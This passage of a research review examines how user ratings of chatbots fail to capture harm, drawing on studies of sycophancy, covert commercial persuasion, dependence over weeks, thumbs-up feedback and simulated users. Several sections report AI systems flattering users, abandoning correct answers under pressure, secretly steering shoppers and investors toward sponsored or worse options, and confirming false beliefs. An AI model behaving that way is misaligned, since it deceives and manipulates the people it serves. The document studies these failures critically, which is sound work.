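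Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, the ordinary version had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and extremely sycophantic. In a test where a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the extremely sycophantic one 9%. Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions and rated it from 1 to 5.

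The objective version received the lowest ratings, averaging 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Ratings of the ordinary version didn't differ significantly from those of either flattering version, so they didn't reflect the drop in accuracy from 60% to 9%.

Participants had little chance to notice that drop, because they were discussing matters of opinion, which have no correct answer for a chatbot to abandon. The objective version may also have differed in tone, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the tone or the disagreement. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. An AI model graded the final emails about equally good whichever version had given the feedback, so users of the objective version got no measurable benefit to reward with higher ratings.

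In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies at five levels, from critical to extremely flattering. Their ratings of trust and competence didn't rise steadily as the replies became more flattering.

The harm is easier to measure when a task has a right answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with an assistant's help. A highly sycophantic version of the assistant reinforced their misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and did poorly. Most participants said they hadn't noticed the flattery.

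### Selling through a chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as "sponsored", without telling most participants. They compared an ordinary search page with four versions of a chatbot.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Spotting score |
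|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. A person's spotting score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing.

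The chatbots relied heavily on talking down the other books. Of the eleven sales tactics the researchers coded, adding caveats about unsponsored books was most strongly associated with shoppers choosing a sponsored book. Shoppers could easily mistake these caveats for honesty.

People in all four chat groups were more satisfied than those who used search, but they weren't more confident that the book suited them or more likely to expect to read it. Participants could also give up their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by about 1 point in the search group. The books hadn't changed, so the drop reflects how people felt about being steered.

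Whether this harmed shoppers is debatable, because the sponsored books were a random selection and presumably as good as the rest. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, removed this doubt by offering two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The effect was no weaker when the researchers presented the chatbot as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest.

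*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used more of the usual questionnaire items. Its 179 participants did everyday tasks with a chatbot that had no adverts, hidden adverts, or adverts with a small "Sponsored" link. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) gives the example of a person who asked for a diet and exercise plan and got a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app.

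People who had used the GPT-4o chatbot with hidden adverts rated it as more credible and helpful than others rated the same model without adverts. They gave these ratings before any question had mentioned advertising. Some thought the advertising links were references to sources. But each group had only about 30 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of at least 0.7 standard deviations, so the adverts may not really have raised ratings. The safer conclusion is that they did no obvious damage. An AI judge, by contrast, gave replies with adverts lower scores than replies without them in every category of a standard test. About half of the people who had the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only four clicked on it.

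Shoppers can also spend more with an assistant they rate poorly. ProMarket, an economics publication, describes an experiment in which people who shopped with conversational AI reported less trust and found the task harder than people who used ordinary search. They still spent more, by over a euro on average with a customised version of the AI, on products that had no better Amazon ratings.

### Asking about manipulation directly

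A questionnaire can ask about manipulation directly, as the Rufus item on sponsored recommendations does. In the book experiment, 22% of the people whose chatbot was openly persuading them reported noticing some bias. The published figures imply that about 10% did when the chatbot only showed sponsored books first. Reports of bias rose by about 12 percentage points, while choices of sponsored books rose by 34. Even if all 22% who reported bias were also swayed, persuasion must have swayed at least another 12 people in every 100 who didn't report any.

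When the chatbot had instructions to hide its persuasion, only 15% of participants reported any bias. An 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 22% requires about 130 people per group, and detecting the rise to 15% requires more than 600. A typical chatbot study has far fewer, so it would probably find no difference in suspicion between a chatbot that is secretly selling and one that isn't.

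People also sometimes say they noticed something when they did not. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of the people who had seen no label identifying the chatbot as AI later said they had seen one.

Asking about manipulation can also change people's opinions. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues mostly began to criticise the adverts after the questions turned to advertising, and people whose chatbot had no adverts also disliked the idea of them. Researchers should therefore ask about quality and trust before they mention manipulation. Answers to a manipulation item also partly reflect a general dislike of adverts.

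People are better at detecting flattery when judging replies that researchers wrote for a test. In the five-level study, ratings of sycophancy increased with the intended level of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) introduces a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy and tests it on three samples of about 290 people. The first sample read excerpts from other people's chats. Flattery of someone else is probably easier to recognise, so a company could learn more by asking outsiders to rate its transcripts than by asking the users themselves.

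In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations and lowered their intention to use the chatbot again. It had no significant effect on their belief that they were right or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

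The difference between opinion and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Participants' belief that they were right fell by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, depending on the banner, only slightly less than the significant 0.11 drop in performance trust. The data are also compatible with a drop in this belief of up to 0.2, more than the 0.15 the researchers had chosen as the smallest effect of interest. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, warning people in advance that a chatbot intended to persuade them did make it less persuasive.

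### Why the ratings miss the harm

Suppose Ines has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot who was right. It takes her side. She finds the conversation easy and feels understood, and she reports both accurately on the rating page.

The chatbot's agreement also gives her a reason to trust it. Suppose she is 80% sure that she was right, and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge (correct 90% of the time) or a useless one (correct half the time). A good judge would agree with her 74% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time. If the chatbot agrees, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is a good judge from 50% to 60%. If it disagrees, she should lower it to 34%. She doesn't have to be vain to reason this way. The same reasoning will lead confident people to put more trust in a chatbot that always agrees, even when they are wrong.

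Even careful and honest people will give the chatbot a high rating, because the harm happens elsewhere or later and they can't see it when the rating page opens. Ines's sister doesn't get an apology, and Ines may not learn the consequences until weeks later. A shopper never finds out how much they would have enjoyed the book the chatbot talked down.

### The value of a pleasant conversation

One objection is that people may know what they are getting from a flattering assistant. Someone who has had a bad day may want comfort rather than a verdict, and a high rating then reflects a real benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues' study with the neutral chatbot offers some support for this view. In one of its experiments, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, and were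 no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to call it the most objective.

People therefore seem able to tell comfort from good advice when they can compare several chatbots. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments could not make that comparison, and some described the flattering AI as fair or honest. Users ordinarily talk to one assistant at a time, so their situation is closer to that of Cheng's participants.

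The comfort people get from a flattering chatbot may also make them less satisfied with their real social lives. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people regularly discussed personal matters with a chatbot. Those with the flattering version ended up less satisfied than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. The effect is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the measure only as exploratory.

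The best answer to the objection is that an assistant can be kind without telling people they are right. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the assistant's reply separately from its verdict. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were right or were willing to make amends, while the verdict had a large effect on both. A company could therefore remove the unearned agreement without making its assistant less warm. The objection is much weaker for hidden adverts, because people can't knowingly want adverts they haven't noticed.

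### When ratings become the target

These problems get worse when a company uses ratings to decide which version of an assistant to release, or to train the next one. Suppose it tests many versions that vary independently in how helpful they are and how much they agree with users. Average ratings vary across versions with a standard deviation of 0.1 points due to helpfulness and 0.3 points due to agreeableness. The variances are 0.01 and 0.09, so on average only a tenth of the winning version's lead comes from helpfulness and the rest from agreeableness.

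These numbers are invented, but agreeableness is probably the easier quality to change. Naveed and Fain lowered satisfaction by 0.64 points just by instructing the model to put accuracy before agreement, with no detectable effect on the quality of people's emails.

Cheng and colleagues warn that training models to please users immediately has probably already made them more sycophantic, and that developers have little reason to stop because flattery encourages people to come back. Consistent with this, the ordinary version of Naveed and Fain's assistant agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time in one test with two possible answers, compared with 55% for the objective version. This doesn't establish that ratings made it sycophantic, though OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too flattering.

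Neither of Naveed and Fain's flattering assistants scored significantly better than the ordinary version, so ratings may not push a model towards more flattery. But neither scored significantly worse, so a company that watched only its ratings wouldn't notice if a new version started to give up its correct answers. Satisfaction scores might not give the company a reason to stop using its assistant to sell products either, because shoppers in the book experiment preferred even the persuasive chatbots to ordinary search.

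A company can reduce this risk by using ratings only to choose among versions that have already passed other tests. These tests could measure how often each version sticks to a correct answer when a user objects, and whether shoppers who use it choose sponsored products more often than they would from a neutral list.

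## Studies over weeks and records from deployed assistants

A company that uses ratings to choose between versions of an assistant assumes that the opinions people give minutes after a task will still hold weeks later. Most of the ratings described so far came from a single sitting, so they aren't enough to test that assumption. Better evidence comes from experiments where the same people rate an assistant repeatedly, and from records from assistants that people use in everyday life.

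### Twenty ratings of the same chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions sociable (joking, expressing feelings and showing an interest in the user) and others formal. Half of the participants discussed emotional and personal topics, and half discussed UK policy. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on sliders for how likeable, engaging and helpful it was.

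In the first session, people rated the sociable versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, so a one-session study would have overstated the lasting advantage nearly threefold. About half of this change came from novelty wearing off, as ratings of the sociable versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the study. The rest came from ratings of the formal versions, which rose by 0.19 points per session as people grew to like them more. Moving the same sliders 20 times may also have pushed people towards a routine answer, which would shrink any gap.

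The sociable and formal versions differed in helpfulness ratings by only 0.2 points on average, and the difference didn't change significantly over the month. The topic mattered more. Emotional conversations were at first rated more likeable and engaging than policy conversations, but both advantages faded. Their helpfulness ratings also fell by 0.28 points per session relative to policy conversations, or about 5 points in total. A first-session rating was therefore a reasonable guide to which version people would find more helpful a month later, but it didn't predict well how helpful they would find an assistant they kept using for emotional support.

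### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues used the likeability and engagingness ratings to measure liking. They measured wanting by asking participants once a week to rate the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

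Agreement with that statement rose by 1.9 points per week on average, and slightly faster for the more sociable versions, which people were coming to like less. Kirk and colleagues see this as an early sign of dependence, but the rise came mainly from the final week, when the conversations were about to end permanently. The statement then described a larger loss than it had in week two, so people may have agreed with it more without wanting the chatbot any more than before. Some may also have been sorry to lose a paid daily routine.

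The researchers also measured behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. The 44% who said goodbye had an average sadness rating of 65.6, compared with 35.9 for everyone else. Answers to the sadness item were therefore related to what people did, at least on the same day, although some people probably said goodbye only out of politeness. People who had used sociable versions rated their sadness about 6 points higher than people who had used formal ones, but they were not significantly more likely to say goodbye.

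Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. But wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would be in that group by chance if the two trends were unrelated. For most people, liking and wanting still moved together. The grouping also ignores the size of the changes, so a tiny decline in liking counts the same as a steep one. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a sociable version instead of a formal one. A month with a sociable version did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

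### Saying you'll return and returning

Reuse intention should be one of the easiest ratings to check. Researchers can ask people whether they would use the assistant again, then record who does so unprompted over the next month. Neither the Rufus study nor Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery did this.

Long studies don't automatically solve this problem. Kirk and colleagues asked participants at the end how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. Users of sociable versions gave answers 5.8 points higher than users of formal ones, after adjusting for their answers at the start. But the question was about AI companionship in general, and participants couldn't return to the study's chatbot because its servers were shutting down. During the study, participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, and 91% of those who began the conversations finished.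 Because so few people left, there was little variation in whether people came back that ratings could predict.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that has a similar limitation. The researchers instructed 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes, with little change over the month, so the log mostly shows that they followed instructions.

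A proper test needs an assistant that people are free to ignore. For example, researchers could ask 100 people whether they would use a chatbot again, then check the logs a month later to see whether they did.

| | Returned | Didn't return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would use it again | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Said they wouldn't | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The answers greatly overestimated how many people would return, since 70% said yes and only 28% came back. They are still useful, because 36% of those who said yes returned, compared with 10% of those who said no. The correlation between answer and return is only 0.26, which many researchers would call weak. But even if all 28 people who returned had said yes, the correlation would be only 0.41, because far more people said yes than returned. Researchers should therefore report the return rate for each answer as well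 as the correlation.

The follow-up period also has to suit the product. A month is long enough for a general assistant that people might open every day. For a shopping assistant, return visits over a month would largely reflect who needed to buy something. Researchers could instead count how often people who shopped again chose the assistant over ordinary search.

### What minutes of use can mean

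The average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial did little more than the minimum, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute a day to nearly 28. Fang and colleagues compared these logged minutes with questionnaires about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). By the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores.

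The researchers didn't assign people to long or short use, so the extra minutes may not have caused these outcomes. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons might have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month might be due to the season or holidays.

Participants were randomly assigned to a text chatbot, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and comparing these versions gives a different picture of long use. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Yet at the same amount of use, those with the engaging voice reported less dependence than those with text, though the advantage of voice shrank among heavier users. A company that treated extra minutes as a warning sign would have worried about the wrong version, but it would still have needed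 to track minutes to notice the heavy users, who reported the most problems.

The questionnaires also could not distinguish well between low levels of dependence. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people were at or near the bottom. A few people can therefore become much more dependent while the average hardly changes.

Fang and colleagues also asked about trust at the end of the trial, and people who trusted the chatbot more reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. This result was exploratory, and how people tend to use rating scales may explain part of it. Still, it is a reason to check who trusts the assistant and how much they use it before treating a rising trust score as good news.

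### The people who stay to the end

Studies that repeat a questionnaire over several weeks can lose many participants. In the Talk2AI dataset, which Carrillo and colleagues also used to retest the TILLMI trust scale, 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four weekly conversations. The researchers kept 770 of those 814, or 29% of everyone who registered.

After each conversation, participants answered five questions:

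- how convinced they were of their initial arguments
- how much the conversation had changed their opinion
- how much it had felt like talking to a human
- how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a charity related to the topic
- what they now thought about the topic, in at least 50 words

None of the questions asks whether the chatbot was helpful or whether the person would choose to use it again, so the dataset is more useful for studying persuasion than satisfaction. Carrillo and colleagues describe the data but don't analyse how the feedback changed from week to week. Anyone who does that analysis will need to interpret the numbers carefully. In one sample record, a participant was 100% convinced of their initial arguments but also rated the change in their opinion at 50 out of 100. Both can be true if the chatbot gave them new reasons for an old view, but a researcher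 couldn't tell that from either number alone. The participant's written answer reads like a reference article on climate change, with bullet points, and may not describe their own thoughts.

When participants drop out, the average rating can rise even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 people rate a chatbot 4 out of 5 after the first week and 40 rate it 2, for an average of 3.2. If the 40 dissatisfied people leave, the average in week four is 4.0. Carrillo and colleagues avoid this error by keeping only people who completed every week, so each weekly average covers the same group. But that group consists of people willing to have four long conversations with a chatbot, and their ratings may not represent the people who left.

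### Thumbs-up, thumbs-down and the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT and Claude let users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down during ordinary use. Companies can collect these ratings in huge numbers without recruiting anyone, but only from people who choose to click, which can skew the results a great deal. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them click thumbs-up, while 10% of the 100 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The company receives 9 positive and 10 negative ratings, so 47% are positive although 90% of users are satisfied. If a chattier version makes satisfied users twice as likely to click, the positive share rises to 64% without anyone being more satisfied.

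OpenAI used such ratings to train the GPT-4o update that it released in April 2025 and soon withdrew for being too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added thumbs ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

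Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test of the new version with a small number of users. In these tests, it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

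It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The A/B test's failure is easier to explain, since all of its measures depended on users' immediate reactions and could therefore agree with one another and still miss the problem. User feedback was still useful after the release, as one of the signals OpenAI watched over the two days in which it concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended.

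### Approval of conversations that may do harm

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compares thumbs ratings with possible harm more systematically. It looks for conversations with Claude that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgment or making important personal decisions for them. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

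The researchers then used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. So did conversations in which the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when people had acted on the AI's advice, or adopted its moral judgment, in a way that clashed with their own values. These users often expressed regret, such as "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had written, so approval fell in the cases where people could see that something had gone wrong.

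The study has no ratings of a safer reply to the same request, so it can't show that users preferred the risky replies to the alternatives. People who turn to Claude about a quarrel or a crisis might be more grateful for any answer than people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, though, which makes this explanation less likely. They used another version of Claude to classify the conversations. Its severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. An error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one and change whether the conversation is counted.

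The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues note that this might partly reflect a change in who gives ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people have a reason to complain about them, so emotional conversations make up more of the remaining ratings. A trend in thumbs ratings can therefore come from changes in the assistant, its users or which users give ratings.

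Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily reproduce the bias in raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed how often disempowering replies appeared.

### Reading what users type next

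Researchers can also look for signs of doubt in conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message after each. The conversations came from two public collections, one of chats people shared online and one of chats users agreed to contribute. In about three quarters of cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted these replies into three groups.

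| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Asks for evidence, an explanation or confirmation | "Are you sure it fits under the sofa?" |
| Challenging | Says the answer is wrong or offers a correction | "The maker's website says it doesn't." |
| Accepting | Carries on without visible doubt | "OK, how long is the warranty?" |

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. That figure includes weak checks such as asking "Are you sure?", which relies on the same system that may have made the mistake. Users also often had little to inspect. Although 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, only 1.3% included a written-out web address. The released records may have lost some links.

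Accepting is the hardest label to interpret. It could mean that the user believed the answer, looked it up elsewhere and found it correct, or didn't care enough to argue. The records don't include clicks on sources or visits to other websites. Participants in *Is That Clear?* often opened linked sources, and a transcript would not show those visits. Biswas and Lin also had to exclude answers that received no reply. If Ines reads the chatbot's final recommendation and buys the vacuum cleaner without replying, her most important decision is missing from the data.

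Even the 28.7% figure is approximate. One person reviewed 200 replies that the language model had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels respectively. Nobody measured how many cases of either the model had missed.

The study does show that scrutiny is concentrated in particular conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Counting messages or minutes would make these users look highly engaged. Some of them probably were, but others must have spent most of the conversation trying to get a correct answer.

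### What logs and questionnaires each miss

Logs don't depend on memory, and they include people who would never fill in a questionnaire. But opposite experiences can produce the same record.

| What the log shows | A good explanation | A bad explanation | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long conversation | The user is interested | The assistant keeps getting it wrong, or the user finds it hard to stop | Corrections in the transcript, and asking whether the user got what they wanted |
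| Daily return | The assistant is useful | The user feels unable to cope without it | Asking about liking and dependence separately |
| No follow-up question | The user has a good answer | The user has given up, or believes a mistake | Source visits, and what the user did next |
| Thumbs-up | The answer was good | The answer was wrong but flattering | An outsider's check of the answer |

Some long conversations in the Claude data came from people who consulted Claude before almost every action, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Average session length would not distinguish them from people enjoying a long discussion of history.

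Questionnaires can distinguish many of these cases, because a person can say that a long conversation was frustrating. But they miss people who have stopped using the assistant, mistakes that users haven't noticed, and any change of opinion after the rating page closes.

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are much easier to log than success, but the people in Kirk and colleagues' study whose wanting rose as their liking fell might well have returned every day if they could. A company could find out whether users succeeded by asking a random sample of them a month later, including people who had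 stopped using the assistant, though many of those who had stopped probably wouldn't reply.

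## Simulated participants and automated survey answers

Following users for a month is expensive, and even a study of 40 shoppers can take weeks to plan and run. Assistants can change faster than that, so some researchers have started using language models to simulate users. In the Rufus study, Sun and colleagues built a simulated counterpart for each of their 40 participants, then had it do the same two shopping tasks and fill in the same questionnaire.

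### Forty shoppers and their counterparts

Each simulated counterpart was the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a written description of one participant's background, shopping habits, personality and daily routine. A program called UXAgent showed the model a simplified text version of Amazon's pages, and the model chose each action, such as clicking, typing or going back, from a short list. After each task, the model answered the questionnaire based on the description and a log of its actions.

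The counterparts' ratings didn't differ significantly from people's on five items (query match, coherence, enjoyment, helpfulness and trust). They did differ on preference for Rufus over search, though the paper is inconsistent about the direction, and on satisfaction with the chosen product. People's satisfaction averaged 4.5 and the counterparts' averaged 3.97. Sun and colleagues contradict these results in their conclusion, where they write that the counterparts overestimated satisfaction and helpfulness.

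The simulated counterparts sent about as many messages as people did (2.1 per session against 1.9), but they clicked on more of the recommended products (1.9 against 1.2) and acted in a very different order. A person and their counterpart chose the same product in only 1.3% of sessions.

Checking whether a simulated counterpart chose the same product as its human participant is a harsh test, because Amazon sells many nearly identical products. One participant chose a 27-inch 4K monitor from LG, and her counterpart chose a 4K monitor from MSI. A fairer test is whether the counterpart predicted a person's choice better than another participant's choice would have. Among the human participants, 23% of selections were duplicates. If about 20 people did each task and most duplicates came in pairs, two random participants would have chosen the same product 1% to 2% of the time. The counterparts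 apparently did no better, though one match in 80 is too few to rule out a small advantage.

Sun and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.9 for the decision to buy or not. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the predictions include most of the real purchases and few false ones. But all the human participants chose a product, so a program that always answered "buy" would have scored 1.0.

In their written comments, the counterparts rarely mentioned frustration and mostly praised Rufus as efficient and well organised. A company that read only those comments might not have learned that Rufus got a shopper's gender wrong.

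Some of the agreement in ratings may also come from how the simulated counterparts were created. Sun and colleagues write that they based the counterparts' descriptions partly on participants' feedback after the tasks. If that feedback included opinions of Rufus, the descriptions already contained some of the answers the counterparts were supposed to predict.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

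Sun and colleagues write that they compared the ratings with paired t-tests, but they report the results of Welch's t-tests. A paired test checks whether the average difference between each person's rating and their counterpart's is zero. Welch's test treats people and counterparts as two unrelated groups. The paired test is more sensitive if counterparts tend to give high ratings when their own person does.

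With 40 ratings on each side, Welch's test on the published satisfaction figures would give a p-value of about .003, but the paper reports one below .001. With 80 on each side, the p-value would be far below .001, so participants probably answered the questionnaire after each of the two tasks. If so, the test treats two ratings from the same person as if they came from different people, which usually makes the result look more certain than it is.

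Neither test can establish that two averages are the same. With 40 pairs, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.44 standard deviations of the within-pair differences. If the other items varied about as much as satisfaction did, that is roughly half a point on a five-point scale. The test would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. An error of that size matters because flattery raised ratings by about that much in Cheng and colleagues' live chats.

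To show that two averages are close, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore, such as 0.3 points. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of −0.3 or lower and the other to rule out +0.3 or higher. If both are significant at the 5% level, researchers can conclude that the averages are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.3 and +0.3.

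Suppose simulated counterparts rate trust 0.12 points higher on average than people do, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.08. That standard deviation follows from the satisfaction figures if the ratings within a pair are unrelated.

| Number of pairs | 90% confidence interval | Ordinary t-test | Equivalence test (margin 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.17 to 0.41 | No significant difference | Equivalence not shown |
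| 400 | 0.03 to 0.21 | Significant difference | Equivalent |

The data from 40 pairs are too imprecise to show either a difference or equivalence, while with 400 pairs the difference is real but too small to matter. A study with 40 pairs could pass this equivalence test only if the average difference were almost exactly zero. A study would need about 111 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero.

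Studies outside simulation research also commonly treat a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence. *Slide to Report* (2026), which compares two ways to report motion sickness in virtual reality, calls the interfaces "statistically equivalent" on the System Usability Scale because a test of the difference gave p = 1.00. That result means only that neither group ranked higher in this sample. The published test statistic implies about 67 participants, and with a sample that size the true difference could still be about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction.

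### The same average from different people

Even a successful equivalence test shows only that the averages are close. Suppose five people rate their trust in a chatbot, and two companies each try to simulate them.

| | Person's rating | First company's counterpart | Second company's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Person 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
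| Person 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

All three averages are identical, but the first company's counterparts give everyone the same rating, and the second's reverse everyone's rating except person 3's. To detect these errors, researchers have to report how strongly ratings correlate across pairs and how far apart the two ratings in a pair typically are. Sun and colleagues had the data to do so but report neither.

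They would also need to compare the counterparts with a simple rule. At least six in ten people gave the top satisfaction rating, so always predicting 5 would be right at least that often, without using any information about individual people.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested how well four language models could predict individual people's answers to two large surveys, one on American social attitudes and one on values in 63 countries. Each model was given a respondent's demographic details and asked for that person's answers. The simplest baseline was a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among people with the same details. The best models only tied with the table on the American survey, and all four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on the international one. The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably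 well, so a check of averages would have missed the problem.

The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. A person's politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Chen and colleagues found that larger models also exaggerated group differences. A company that used simulated shoppers to compare older and younger customers, for example, might therefore find a large difference where there is almost none.

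### Where simulated ratings work

A company choosing between two versions of an assistant needs simulated users to respond to the change roughly as people would, but it may not need them to match individual people. The Rufus study couldn't test how simulated users respond to a change because it had only one version of the assistant.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared open language models with people, using an existing experiment. In that experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. The answers varied in topic and in how confident they sounded. When the models were given the same choice, the best one differed from the human results by 22.5 percentage points on average. It was also worse at predicting the differences between topics than assuming there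 were none (an average error of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6).

One model did much better at ranking. Its reliance rates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's, mostly because both relied more on confident answers. A designer could therefore have used it to learn that confident wording increases reliance, but not by how much. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

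Other successes also involve broad patterns. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-3, given the backgrounds of real American voters, produced answers that correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.94. In a study of laptops, GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for extra storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures. Models can learn from the long written record on questions like these, but little has been written about how it feels to use a newly released chatbot feature.

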